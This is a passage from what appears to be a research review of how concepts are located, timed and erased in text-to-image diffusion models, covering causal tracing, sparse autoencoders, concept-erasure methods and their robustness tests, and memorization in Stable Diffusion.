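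Guo and colleagues also combined their method with Park and Jo's partly revealed answers. They tested LLaDA on free-form questions that it had answered wrongly before editing, giving half credit for partly correct answers. The average score rose from 0.250 to 0.430 on the original prompts and from 0.187 to 0.352 on paraphrases. Covering more wordings and more stages of the answer therefore seem to fix different failures. LLaDA still gave completely wrong answers to more than half of the paraphrased questions.

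## Visual concepts across the parts and denoising steps of image generators

Like a masked language model, an image generator builds its output over many steps. A researcher who wants to find where Stable Diffusion produces the style of Van Gogh therefore has to search the denoising steps as well as the parts of the network, but the first studies searched only the parts.

### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

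Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied causal tracing to Stable Diffusion's 12-block text encoder and 70-layer U-Net. For a caption such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh", they added noise to the vectors for the artist's name, which removed the style from the image. They then restored one layer's clean values and checked whether the style came back. They did the same for objects, colours and actions.

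A prompt has no single correct image whose probability the researchers could compare between runs, so they used the CLIP score, a separate model's rating of how well an image matches a caption. They used people's judgements on ten prompts per attribute to set the score above which a layer counted as causal.

For all four attributes, the only site in the text encoder that passed was the first self-attention layer at the last token of the words naming the attribute. In the U-Net, many layers passed, most of them in the upsampling blocks, and the set differed by attribute. The U-Net's first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. The middle block's cross-attention mattered only for actions. Cross-attention layers otherwise did poorly, although the prompt enters the U-Net through them.

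Restoring some layers recovered the image even when the researchers had added noise to the entire prompt. As in language models, a restored layer's clean values also reflect what earlier layers computed, so a high score doesn't show that the layer itself stores the style.

The researchers also restored the chosen layer at every denoising step, so the method can't show when a layer matters. A layer that matters only in the first five steps can get the same score as one that matters throughout.

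### A fast edit to the text encoder

The single site in the text encoder made a very simple edit possible. The self-attention layer ends with a matrix that produces its output. To replace Van Gogh's style with that of a generic painting, the method, DiffQuickFix, runs the encoder on both phrases. It records *k*, the matrix's input for "Van Gogh", and *v*, its output for "painting". It then looks for a new matrix *W* that sends *k* close to *v* while staying close to the old matrix *W′*. With several pairs of phrases, it minimizes

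*Σ‖Wkᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ‖W − W′‖²*

which has an exact solution:

*W = (λW′ + Σvᵢkᵢᵀ)(λI + Σkᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹*

For a single pair in which *k* has length 1, the new output for "Van Gogh" is the weighted average *(v + λW′k) / (1 + λ)*. If λ is 0.25, the output is 80% "painting" and 20% "Van Gogh". Any input at right angles to *k* produces the same output as before.

The edit takes under a second, about a thousandth of the time needed to fine-tune the U-Net, and it lowered the CLIP scores for the removed styles and objects about as much as fine-tuning did. It could also remove ten concepts at once. When Basu and colleagues edited the model to associate the US president with Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump, the score for the old fact fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and the score for the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

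The same edit had almost no effect in the text encoder's other 11 self-attention layers, whereas ROME could change a fact at nearly any layer of GPT-J. ROME searches for a layer output that will produce the new answer. DiffQuickFix only replaces the layer's output with the one it would normally produce for another phrase, which will change little if the layer usually contributes little about the artist.

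### Other text encoders

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found the single site again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SDXL, which combines two text encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses the encoder of the language model T5. About 5% of the layers in SDXL's U-Net passed the tracing test, and no layer in DeepFloyd's U-Net had a strong effect.

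They therefore tried another method, LocoGen. It gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the attribute, such as Van Gogh's style, while the other layers still receive the original prompt. If the style disappears from the image, those layers control it. The groups contained two to five layers, and the table shows the first layer of each.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
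|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL (70 cross-attention layers) | 45 | 15 | 45 |

The locations were the same in OpenJourney as in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The two models have similar architectures, but OpenJourney was trained further on images from the generator Midjourney. In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the prompt. Layers starting at layer 6 controlled the identity of "The British Monarch", and layers starting at layer 12 controlled the identity of "The President of the United States".

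Exact edits like DiffQuickFix's also failed in DeepFloyd. These edits change how the model responds to the subject's last token. But DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5, uses bidirectional attention, unlike the other models' encoders, so later tokens also carry information about the subject.

The results of LocoGen and causal tracing on cross-attention in Stable Diffusion seem to conflict because the two methods test different things. Causal tracing tests whether restoring one layer's clean values is enough to bring the style back, while LocoGen tests whether the style survives when a few layers no longer receive it. As in the toy model with the AND gate, a component can be necessary without being sufficient. LocoGen also tests only cross-attention layers, so it can't find contributions from elsewhere.

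### Diffusion transformers

Many newer generators replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a stack of similar blocks that all work at the same resolution. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) studied three of these generators, PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA, in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*. For each block, they measured the size of the vectors that a concept's words add to the image through attention. They then gave the blocks with the largest vectors a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" instead of "the Batman walking through a desert", to see whether the concept disappeared.

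Concepts were concentrated in a few blocks in SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, withholding the concept from the top blocks removed copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities much more effectively than animals. The spread also varied within a single category. Withholding the artist's name from four of PixArt-α's 28 blocks was enough to remove the style of about 80% of artists, but Picasso's style took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about 12.

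The ranking is a good shortcut, but it doesn't always pick the most effective blocks. The six top-ranked blocks reduced a measure of style similarity by 0.070, and the best run of six neighbouring blocks reduced it by 0.081. Finding that run took 28 times as long as using the ranking. Zarei and colleagues also fine-tuned PixArt-α to forget the styles of 30 artists. Training only five blocks removed the styles about as well as training the whole model and did less damage to related styles.

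### Choices the prompt leaves open

All these methods start from something named in the prompt, but images also show attributes that the prompt leaves open. For example, "a photo of a person" doesn't specify a gender, but the image will usually show one. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) generated images from prompts like this in Stable Diffusion 1.5, labelled them with a classifier, and trained probes to predict the labels from each layer's activations. The probes were more accurate after self-attention layers, which exchange information between regions of the image, than after cross-attention layers. Accuracy was highest around the middle block.

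They then steered the model along the probes' directions to make its images more balanced. The table shows how far the proportions in the images are from the target proportions, so lower is better.

| Attribute | No steering | Steering after cross-attention | Steering after self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.365 | 0.085 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.612 | 0.273 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.428 | 0.298 |

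If the target for gender is an even split, 0.564 corresponds to about 90 to 10 and 0.085 to about 56 to 44. Zaleska and colleagues conclude that the model determines these attributes in self-attention. Their fine-tuning results are less clear, because training the self-attention layers worked better than training the cross-attention layers for gender (0.463 against 0.535) but worse for age and race. Self-attention is evidently a good place to steer the model, but this doesn't establish that the model determines the attributes there.

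When SDXL was given the prompt "a photo of the USA president", steering the 20 self-attention layers with the most accurate probes towards Barack Obama succeeded in 83% of images. Steering all 70 layers succeeded in 91% but changed the rest of the picture much more. Steering 20 random layers succeeded in 51%, although some of those images might have shown Obama without steering.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, steering began at step 15, when the probes had become clearly better than chance. A probe trained on the first few steps would have detected little sign of the choice.

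### Reading the layout in the first step

To follow concepts over time, researchers often use sparse autoencoders. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of feature activations, *z*, and keeps only the few largest. The decoder has a fixed direction, *f*, for each feature and uses the active ones to rebuild the vector:

*x ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …*

Here *b* is a constant vector. Training makes the rebuilt vector as close to the original as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, many come to represent something recognizable. For example, where a dog stands on grass, the vector might be roughly 5 times a "fur" direction plus 3 times a "grass" direction. A researcher can read the activations to see which features are present, or add and subtract directions to see which ones have an effect.

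In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate autoencoders for three blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and for the first, middle and last of 50 denoising steps. They labelled each feature by checking which objects it overlapped in finished images. To predict where a church would appear, they looked up the most active features in each cell of the network's grid and marked the cells whose labels were close in meaning to "church".

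They scored each prediction by dividing the area it shared with the real object by the total area the two covered. Over 5,000 prompts, predictions from the middle block averaged about 0.26 at the first step. Two shapes of equal size get this score when they share about 41% of their area. The predictions are rough, but at that step the network's own estimate of the finished image shows nothing recognizable. Some of the overlap may come from patterns common to many images, such as sky at the top.

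The score had nearly levelled off by the middle step. It may understate the true accuracy at the last step, because automatic tools produced the reference outlines, which were often worse than the predictions.

### Early, middle and late edits

Tinaz and colleagues then edited features in the middle block during one stage of generation at a time. For layout, they tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the image by strengthening its features there and weakening them elsewhere. For style, they strengthened a feature, such as one for a cartoon look, across the whole image.

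| Stage | Layout edit | Style edit |
|---|---|---|
| Early (first 40% of generation) | Moves the object | Changes the composition but doesn't add the style |
| Middle (next 40%) | Doesn't move the object, and can distort the image | Adds the style and keeps the composition |
| Late (last 20%) | Changes small details | Changes only fine texture |

In one attempt to move a book at the middle stage, the large book stayed in place and a teacup in the chosen quarter of the image turned into another book.

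Layout edits fail in the middle stage, even though the layout is by then easier to read than in the early stage. This is probably because the network receives the partly made image again at every step. Once that image shows where the book is, the downsampling blocks can detect its position, and the U-Net's shortcuts carry that information past the middle block. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that such leakage weakened even their successful early edits, which needed to be strong. Information also bypassed the edits because they changed only one of the two runs used in guidance, a common technique in which the network runs both with and without the prompt at each step and the generator exaggerates the difference. They edited the run with the prompt.

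The failure of early style edits is harder to interpret. Tinaz and colleagues chose the cartoon feature from the middle step's autoencoder, and for the first step they used the feature with the most similar label. If no early feature represents a cartoon look, the edit may have strengthened something else. Either way, a researcher who tested this feature only at the first step would wrongly conclude that the middle block has no control over style.

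### When a concept becomes fixed

Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, tested how late in denoising a change of prompt can still add a concept to an image, without looking inside the network. They started an image with a neutral prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and switched at a chosen step to "a realistic photo of an old person". A model that answers questions about images then judged whether the person looked old. They repeated this with 100 random seeds at each step, and tested about 800 combinations of concept and setting in five generators.

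Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to be in the prompt early. Age and gender could be added later, and accessories later still. Adding an accessory to the prompt still worked half the time at 54% of the way through generation in Stable Diffusion 2.1, 59% in SDXL and 47% in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Concepts generally became fixed earlier and more abruptly in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, which use a newer training method called rectified flow.

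The setting also affected how late in denoising SDXL could add a concept. It could add a baby later in a playground than at a bus stop, and hospital scrubs later in a hospital than on a street. Unusual combinations have to start earlier, perhaps because the rest of the image is already developing in a way that doesn't suit them.

Style can become fixed early even though the style edits of Tinaz and colleagues worked only in the middle stage. Both findings can be true because a switched prompt stays in force until the end, while their edits lasted for one stage. Suppose a model forms a style between steps 15 and 30. Switching the prompt at step 5 will work, because the new prompt is still there at step 15, but an edit that covers only steps 1 to 10 will not. The switching test measures the latest step at which a new prompt can still change the style, which can be well before the steps where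 most of the style forms. The two studies also used different models, and a direct edit to a feature can be stronger than a change of prompt.

Sammani and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, switching from "an old person" to "a person". Removal tended to stop working considerably earlier than insertion. They suggest that the original prompt has already established the concept in the image. The neutral prompt is also a weak instruction, because an image of an old person already satisfies it.

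### One set of features for every step

Because Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each step, they couldn't directly check whether the same feature was active at two steps. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained a single autoencoder on all 50 steps of SDXL and four attention blocks: one downsampling, the middle and two upsampling. The autoencoder has 10,240 features, of which at most 20 are active at any position.

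To find the features for a concept, they compared matched prompts with and without it. A feature ranks highly if its share of the total activation is much larger when the concept is present. They then checked how many of a concept's top five features at the initial step were still among the top five later. In the downsampling block, the average overlap fell from 0.746 to 0.485 during generation, and it also fell in the other three blocks. Under either common definition of overlap, a typical concept still had two or three of its five initial features at the end.

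Activity also shifted between blocks, with the downsampling block's share generally falling and the shares of the middle block and one of the upsampling blocks rising. For trains, benches, horses and aeroplanes, the leading features in the downsampling block were active early and then faded, while those in the upsampling block appeared later. The downsampling block was still the largest contributor for most concepts.

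Other results suggest more stability. For eight kinds of object, Lei and Yao averaged the feature rankings over a range of steps and compared the top ten features under three changes. They measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| What they changed | Overlap | Approximate number shared, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| The half of the prompts used | 0.811 | 9 |
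| The range of steps | 0.735 | 8.5 |
| The random seeds | 0.525 | 7 |

The 0.735 is compatible with the fall to 0.485 because averaging over a range of steps smooths out changes between individual steps, and a feature can drop further in rank and still stay on a list of ten than on a list of five. The leading features seem to change gradually. More surprisingly, new random seeds changed the list more than a different range of steps did. A researcher who located a concept with one seed could mistake a property of those images for a property of the model.

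The autoencoder may also cause some of the change over time. For each feature, its encoder adds a learned offset that depends on the step and block, so a feature can become less active partly because its offset has fallen. Comparing prompts with and without the concept should cancel much of this effect, but not all of it, because the autoencoder keeps only the 20 largest activations.

### Moving to another block or losing influence

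An edit to a feature can stop working because the concept now depends on other features, perhaps in another block. It can also stop working while the feature stays as active as before, because the rest of the network no longer responds to it. In their appendix, Lei and Yao separate a feature's identity from its effect. Feature *j* has the same direction, *D*, in every block and at every step, but a small increase in its activation changes the course of denoising by approximately

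*effect per unit of activation = κ × σ × J × D*

The number κ depends on the step's noise level, and σ is the typical size of the block's output. The matrix *J* describes how the rest of the network responds to a small change at that point. It varies with the block, the step, the prompt and the image so far.

In a simplified example where the whole effect is a single number, a feature might have an activation of 2 at both an early and a late step, but an effect per unit of activation of 3 early and 0.1 late. Its contribution would then fall from 6 to 0.2 although its activation hadn't changed. If the concept had instead moved to another block, this feature's activation might fall from 2 to 0 while that of a feature in the other block rose from 0 to 2. Editing the first feature at the late step would fail in both cases, but editing the second at that step would work only if the concept had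 moved.

Tinaz and colleagues' layout results look like a loss of influence, since the layout remained readable in the middle block after edits there had stopped working. But they edited no other block, so a late layout edit might still have worked elsewhere. Lei and Yao's results look like movement, at least in part, but activations alone don't show which features affect the image. Researchers could separate the two explanations by editing the shared features in one block and one stage at a time, which neither study did.

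Even a feature that is active at a late step may only be repeating what an earlier step supplied. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, addressed this by removing the predictable part of each activation. They recorded the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six of its 50 steps and fitted a linear prediction of each recorded activation from the one before:

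*new content = actual activation − activation predicted from the previous recorded step*

If the predicted value is 8 and the actual value is 8, there is no new content, even though the activation is large. If the actual value is 11 instead, the new content is 3. The predictions accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the later activations. Yeung and colleagues then trained one autoencoder on the first activation together with the new content at all five transitions, so each feature describes a full trajectory over time.

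Most of these features (64%) got at least three fifths of their new content at a single transition, compared with 4% for an autoencoder trained on the unprocessed activations. A measure based on simple differences between steps gave 59% and 37%, so some of this gap depends on the linear prediction.

To test the timing, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four steps. They took the five features that changed most and inferred the time of the switch from when those features usually act. They were right in 60% of 1,160 cases, compared with 25%, no better than chance, when they used the autoencoder trained on unprocessed activations. In a diffusion transformer, a classifier using five features identified which of three switching times was used with 62% accuracy, compared with 54% when the features came from an autoencoder that shared them across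 steps.

This method can show when a change occurs and distinguish it from content carried forward. It covers only one layer of each model, so it can't show whether a concept moves between blocks. Yeung and colleagues don't establish what causal role the features play, so a feature that indicates when the tiger appeared may not have produced it.

### Erasing a concept with shared features

Lei and Yao also used their features to erase concepts. At every step and in all four blocks, they subtracted the directions of the ten features they had located for a concept. They tested this on I2P, a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged 139 of the original images but only one of the edited images, which it flagged because of a visible foot. On a standard subset of 142 prompts, the number of flagged images fell from 59 to 1. The best of the five other methods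 they compared left 16 flagged images.

These results show that the features are very useful for controlling nudity, but not that they contain everything the model has learned about it. The method subtracts about five times the highest-ranked feature's current contribution, subject to a limit on the total change. This pushes the image away from nudity instead of just removing the feature, and the push could outweigh contributions from features that the search missed. The test also doesn't cover partly generated images, because every image started from pure noise.

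Erasing an object sometimes left traces of it in the image. When Lei and Yao suppressed features to remove a horse, a person sometimes appeared with a shape or position similar to the horse's, which fits the evidence that layout forms early. Erasing a green truck left its green colour in the background. Some features also serve several concepts. One feature in the middle block ranked among the top ten for cats, dogs and horses, so suppressing it to remove horses could also affect cats and dogs.

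Styles were harder to remove. For cyberpunk, Monet, ukiyo-e, Van Gogh and watercolour, using 50 features per block instead of 10 generally weakened the style further but did not remove it completely. The search excludes features active in more than 90% of cases, since these are usually too general to identify a concept. This can discard features that matter for a style such as cyberpunk, whose lighting and reflections cover the whole scene.

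The method worked better when Lei and Yao generated images from the same prompts they had used to find the features. The Cyberpunk and Monet styles were then replaced by a neutral look, and most of Van Gogh's characteristic patterns disappeared. The features they found were therefore partly specific to those prompts, and a new scene in the same style could depend on other features.

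## Erased concepts when generation starts partway

When Lei and Yao removed nudity from SDXL's images, every image started from pure noise. Researchers usually also start from pure noise when they test concept erasure. They alter an image generator to stop it producing a chosen object, style or kind of content, then request it with an ordinary prompt and count how often it still appears. This count doesn't measure how the altered model would continue a partly made image. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) found in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that some altered models almost never draw an erased object from scratch but often finish one that the original model has started.

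### Avoiding a concept or losing the ability to draw it

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways an erasure can work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model can still draw the concept, but the prompt no longer makes it do so. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the model unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input, and a model prompted for it draws something similar instead. An input other than the word "church" may therefore still lead a model to draw a church if the model merely avoids them. No input should do so if the model has lost the ability, though the damage may then extend to other concepts.

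They compared seven erasure methods, including these four:

- UCE calculates new cross-attention weights directly, without training, so that the concept's words no longer have their usual effect.
- ESD-X trains the cross-attention weights to move the image away from the concept.
- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, changing the U-Net's weights to increase its error on images of the concept.
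- STEREO searches for unusual inputs that bring the concept back, then trains the model against them.

In its simplest form, ESD's training target comes from two noise predictions by the original model on the same noisy image:

*target = prediction without the prompt − (prediction with the prompt − prediction without it)*

If one number in the prediction is 4 without a prompt and 7 with "church", the target is 4 − 3 = 1. The word then changes the prediction by the same amount as before, but in the opposite direction.

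UCE and ESD-X change only the weights through which the prompt enters the U-Net. The weights that turn a rough shape into a detailed building stay the same, so we should expect avoidance.

### The completion test

Lu and colleagues erased ten objects, such as churches and golf balls, and three painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. In their completion test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model finishes the image. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased concept in the finished image. The last column shows how often it recognized other concepts when the prompt asked for them.

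| Method | Ordinary prompt | Erased model takes over after 5 steps | After 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-X | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

The classifier recognized the concept 78.0% of the time when the unedited model ran all 50 steps. UCE's model reached about 80% of that rate after a ten-step start. STEREO and gradient ascent look equally thorough with an ordinary prompt and differ clearly only after a ten-step start.

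The more thorough methods also did more damage to unrelated concepts. If we take 78.0% as a rough baseline for those concepts too, UCE lost about 3 percentage points and gradient ascent about 26.

Changing weights outside cross-attention does not guarantee that a concept is removed. With ESD-U, a version of ESD that isn't limited to cross-attention, the concept still appeared 1.0% of the time with an ordinary prompt, but 32.5% of the time when generation started five steps in and 36.9% when it started ten steps in.

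### What the unfinished image already contains

The main objection to the completion test is that the original model has already drawn part of the concept. It runs for only the first five steps, a tenth of the total, but layout forms in the early steps. In *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave the original Stable Diffusion the prompt "naked woman" for five steps and no prompt for the other 45, and the result could still be explicit. A model that has merely stopped responding to the prompt could therefore finish the concept from what is already in the image.

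Every erased model started from the same kind of unfinished image, but UCE's model finished the concept 62.1% of the time and gradient ascent's only 3.2%. The unfinished image therefore can't explain the whole result, though it does leave both figures open to interpretation. UCE's model may still contain information about what churches look like, or it may be using a general ability to sharpen whatever shapes it receives. Gradient ascent's model may have lost its information about churches, or it may have become bad at finishing images of any kind.

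The best control for UCE would be a model trained without any images of the concept, given the same unfinished images to complete. If it completed 40% of the objects after five steps, UCE's 42.7% would be almost no evidence of retained knowledge, but if it completed 5%, most of UCE's result would need another explanation. Training such a model takes a lot of compute. A control for gradient ascent would take much less, because researchers could give the existing model unfinished images of concepts that were never erased. In the completion test, Lu and colleagues compare the erased models only with the unedited model, which isn't enough to answer either question.

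Their other tests mostly agree with the completion test but have similar problems. Textual inversion, for example, fits a new word vector to 100 images of the concept, so the vector also carries information about the concept. This test brought the concept back 71.2% of the time for UCE and 65.9% for ESD-X, compared with 6.3% for STEREO and 0.6% for gradient ascent.

Another test adds extra noise during generation, without supplying a picture or fitted word. The noise may move the image off the path that avoids the concept. Lu and colleagues made 24 images per prompt and used a separate model to select the one closest to the concept. The concept reappeared 21.9% of the time for UCE and 30.7% for ESD-X. If UCE's ordinary failure rate of 4.4% applied independently to each image, at least one of the 24 would show the concept 66% of the time. Selection alone could therefore account for the increase.

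*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) reports a more extreme result for nine erasure methods. Researchers ran the diffusion process backwards from a picture of the erased concept and found starting noise from which the erased model accurately reconstructed that picture. Starting noise obtained this way retains information about the concept, as *M-ErasureBench* (2025) points out, so the objection applies even when generation appears to start from the beginning.

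In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) supplied the concept inside the network instead. They used a sparse autoencoder to find directions that distinguish one concept from another in the original model, such as cats from dogs, and added these to the erased model's activations throughout generation. Cats returned in 76% of images after UCE and 74% after ESD-X, while random directions of matched strength brought back none. Monet's style didn't return after any of the six erasure methods. The researchers tried two ways of choosing the blocks, and these figures come from whichever worked better.

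The random directions rule out the possibility that just any disturbance of that size would bring cats back, but, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, the added directions may themselves have supplied the cat. Also, some images contained only textures or parts associated with the concept.

### Erasures trained on chosen denoising steps

The completion test shows that an erasure can depend on which model runs the early steps. Some researchers train an erasure only on selected denoising steps, usually to save time and protect the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues' method, Key Step Concept Unlearning, trains on the last 70% of steps for nudity and object classes, the last 50% for styles, and the last 20% for particular people or landmarks.

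They justify this with an argument about coarse and fine detail. At each step, the ideal denoiser restores detail of a given size with a weight that depends on its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

*weight = SNR / (1 + SNR)*

In natural images, large shapes have more power than fine textures, so they rise above the noise sooner. At an early step, a large shape might have an SNR of 4 and a texture 0.05, giving weights of 0.8 and about 0.05. When the noise has fallen enough to make both ratios 100 times higher, the shape's weight is almost 1 and the texture's is 0.83. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the details defining a concept are inaccessible early on, and that training at that stage can only damage the image's structure.

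The argument establishes the order in which coarse and fine detail form, but many concepts are partly coarse. For example, the outline of a naked body is a large shape, and Zhang and colleagues found in their own experiment that five steps can be enough to establish nudity.

Their tests of different ranges are more informative. The table shows the share of detected nudity each erasure removed, how often an attack with optimized prompts brought nudity back, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones. Lower is better for the last two.

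| Method and steps used in training | Nudity removed | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, all steps | 88.2% | 73.7% | 15.4 |
| ESD, first 70% | 90.4% | 57.7% | 69.7 |
| ESD, last 70% | 85.9% | 80.9% | 15.2 |
| Key Step, all steps | 96.0% | 54.5% | 18.8 |
| Key Step, first 70% | 91.1% | 59.8% | 15.6 |
| Key Step, last 70% | 96.5% | 47.2% | 14.1 |

With ESD, training on the early steps removed slightly more nudity and made the erasure more resistant to the attack, but ruined image quality. Training on those steps hardly affected quality with the Key Step method, so the best range of steps to train on depends on the erasure method as well as the concept.

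The erasures also did not fully transfer to steps outside the training range. When Zhang and colleagues left the final steps out of training, the share of nudity removed fell to 88.5%, and the attack succeeded 89.3% of the time. They suggest that the model rebuilt the concept at the end. When they trained on only the last 60% of steps, the share of nudity removed fell to 79.7%.

All these tests generated images from noise using the full 50 steps. With the 70% range, training didn't cover 15 of the early steps, though the edited weights are active there too. Zhang and colleagues didn't give their edited model an unfinished image from the original model to finish. Their method might do well on that test, because it also trains the model to move away from the concept when there is no prompt. Without that part of the training, the share of nudity removed fell from 96.5% to 92.2%.

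Mola, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *SPARE*, train the model to respond to the unwanted prompt as the original model responds to a replacement. They train on the range of steps where the choice of prompt affects the image, which they find by switching from one prompt to the other partway through generation. Switching from "green apple" to "red apple" after five steps no longer changed the colour, but switching from "fox" to "dog" halfway through a 30-step run still produced a dog.

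This range depends on both the erased concept and its replacement, so "Angelina Jolie" has no single range. To replace her with Vin Diesel, Mola and colleagues trained on steps from about 10% to 70% of the way through generation. To replace her with Jennifer Lopez, whose face is more similar, they used about 40% to 90%.

In a small comparison of seven style replacements after brief training, the old style remained in an average of 31% of images with the custom ranges, 37% with all steps, 45% with the last 60% of steps and 55% with the first 60%. Custom ranges did better than all steps in four cases and worse in two. Individual styles differed much more than these averages. Training on late steps removed Picasso's style completely, while training on early steps left it in 52% of images. For the Artist Sketch style, training on late steps left it in 82% of images and training on early steps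 left it in 50%.

Mola and colleagues also tested complete generation, and they say they have not tested whether erased knowledge can be revived. So neither study shows whether training on chosen steps would stop a model from finishing a concept that another model had started.

### From one-step training to longer generation

Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, a paper from October 2026, report an erasure that does carry over to steps outside its training. They used SDXL-Turbo, a version of SDXL that can make an image in one to four steps. Their method works as follows:

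1. Use sparse autoencoders on four cross-attention blocks to find the block and features most closely associated with the concept.
2. Multiply those features by a negative number, usually between −5 and −9, and decode the result into a new target output for the block.
3. Train that block's weights to produce the new output, so that generation no longer needs the autoencoder.

The edit was trained on one-step generation and tested with one and four steps. The table shows how often a detector found no trace of the concept in images from the edited and unedited models.

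| Concept | Unedited, 1 step | Edited, 1 step | Unedited, 4 steps | Edited, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 7.4% | 94.2% | 11.6% | 97.6% |
| Van Gogh | 57.7% | 95.9% | 7.7% | 62.5% |
| Church | 1.6% | 84.4% | 0.8% | 70.4% |
| Parachute | 1.6% | 45.6% | 2.0% | 46.0% |

The erasure of nudity and parachutes transferred fully, although the parachute edit was already weak. The results for churches and Van Gogh got worse. The raw drop for Van Gogh is partly misleading, because the detector missed his style in more than half of the unedited one-step images. Among images where the detector would normally have found his style, the edit removed it from about 90% with one step and 59% with four.

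Xiahou and colleagues also show sample images from runs of up to 30 steps in which the erasure still works, but they don't give success rates for those runs. Their versions for ordinary SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.4 also work well, but they were trained on several steps, so they don't test the same kind of transfer.

They attribute the transfer to the early steps' role in setting the layout. This fits the completion test, where the original model runs the early steps and puts the church in. In a four-step run, by contrast, the edited model receives pure noise at the first step, just as it did in training. If it leaves the church out there, later steps have no church to develop. Later steps may also add much of the style, which would explain the weaker result for Van Gogh. A direct test of the layout explanation would be to run the first of four steps with the original SDXL-Turbo and the other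 three with the edited model.

### Detecting a concept and intervening on it

Xiahou and colleagues use sparse features to construct a training target. Other methods, such as Lei and Yao's SharedSAE, change the features during generation. In June 2026, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues found in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* that the features can detect a concept well and still be a poor place to intervene.

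They studied four sets of autoencoders, including those of SAeUron, an erasure method that multiplies a concept's features by a negative number. An automated judge found visual artifacts, such as grey patches, in 57% of images after erasure with SAeUron and in 2% of images from the unedited model. With a typical multiplier, 27.6% of the altered activation values were outside the range of the original ones, so later layers received inputs unlike those they normally process.

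Cassano and colleagues then used the same features only to mark the parts of the image that contained the concept, and replaced the vectors there with vectors from unmarked parts of the same image. Artifacts fell to 16.3%, while the success rate for removing objects stayed about the same, going from 87.2% to 85.4%. For birds, artifacts fell from 98% of images to 4%, but for humans they stayed at 31%.

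Xiahou and colleagues found the same weakness when they ran SAeUron on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It removed their four concepts 97.4% of the time, but its average FID was much worse than that of their own method (267 compared with 82). A success rate that counts only missing concepts can therefore be high because the method ruined the images.

Marking the concept precisely wasn't enough to remove it reliably either. When Cassano and colleagues replaced only the marked cells of the network's grid, they removed the object 49.1% of the time. Replacing the neighbouring cells as well raised this to 85.4%. Information about an object extends beyond the cells where its features are most active, so replacing only the cells that best outline the object leaves some of that information in place.

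Timing may add to the problem. The marked area is scattered in the early steps and tightens around the object as the image becomes clearer. The detector is therefore most precise late in generation, when Tinaz and colleagues' edits could no longer move an object.

The replacement method's success rate with SAeUron's features fell from 84.6% to 28.3% when Cassano and colleagues attacked it with optimized prompts, so the cleaner images did not mean that the concept was gone.

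## Pruning the neurons linked to memorized images

Concept erasure targets a whole category, such as churches, but a diffusion model can also reproduce individual pictures from its training data. In 2024, two research groups reported that they had traced such pictures to a few neurons, or to about 1% of the weights in certain layers, and that deleting these stopped the copying. In 2026, a team that included all five members of one of those groups recovered most of the pictures from the pruned models by changing only the input.

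### How a model comes to copy a picture

The model usually draws a different image when the starting noise changes, but with a memorized prompt, such as the caption "Living in the Light with Ann Graham Lotz", it draws nearly the same training picture every time. *TACO* (2026) lists two causes: pictures repeated in the training data count for more during training, and very specific captions tie a picture to the words that retrieve it. The copying is a legal problem if the picture is private or copyrighted.

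The distinctive words in a prompt matter when a user types it, but their own vectors matter much less once the text encoder has processed it. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, blanked different vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared the resulting images with the original copies, using a similarity score that is close to 1 for identical images. The similarity was 0.42 after blanking the vectors of the prompt's words, 0.95 after blanking the vector that marks the end of the text, and 0.07 after blanking the padding that follows it.

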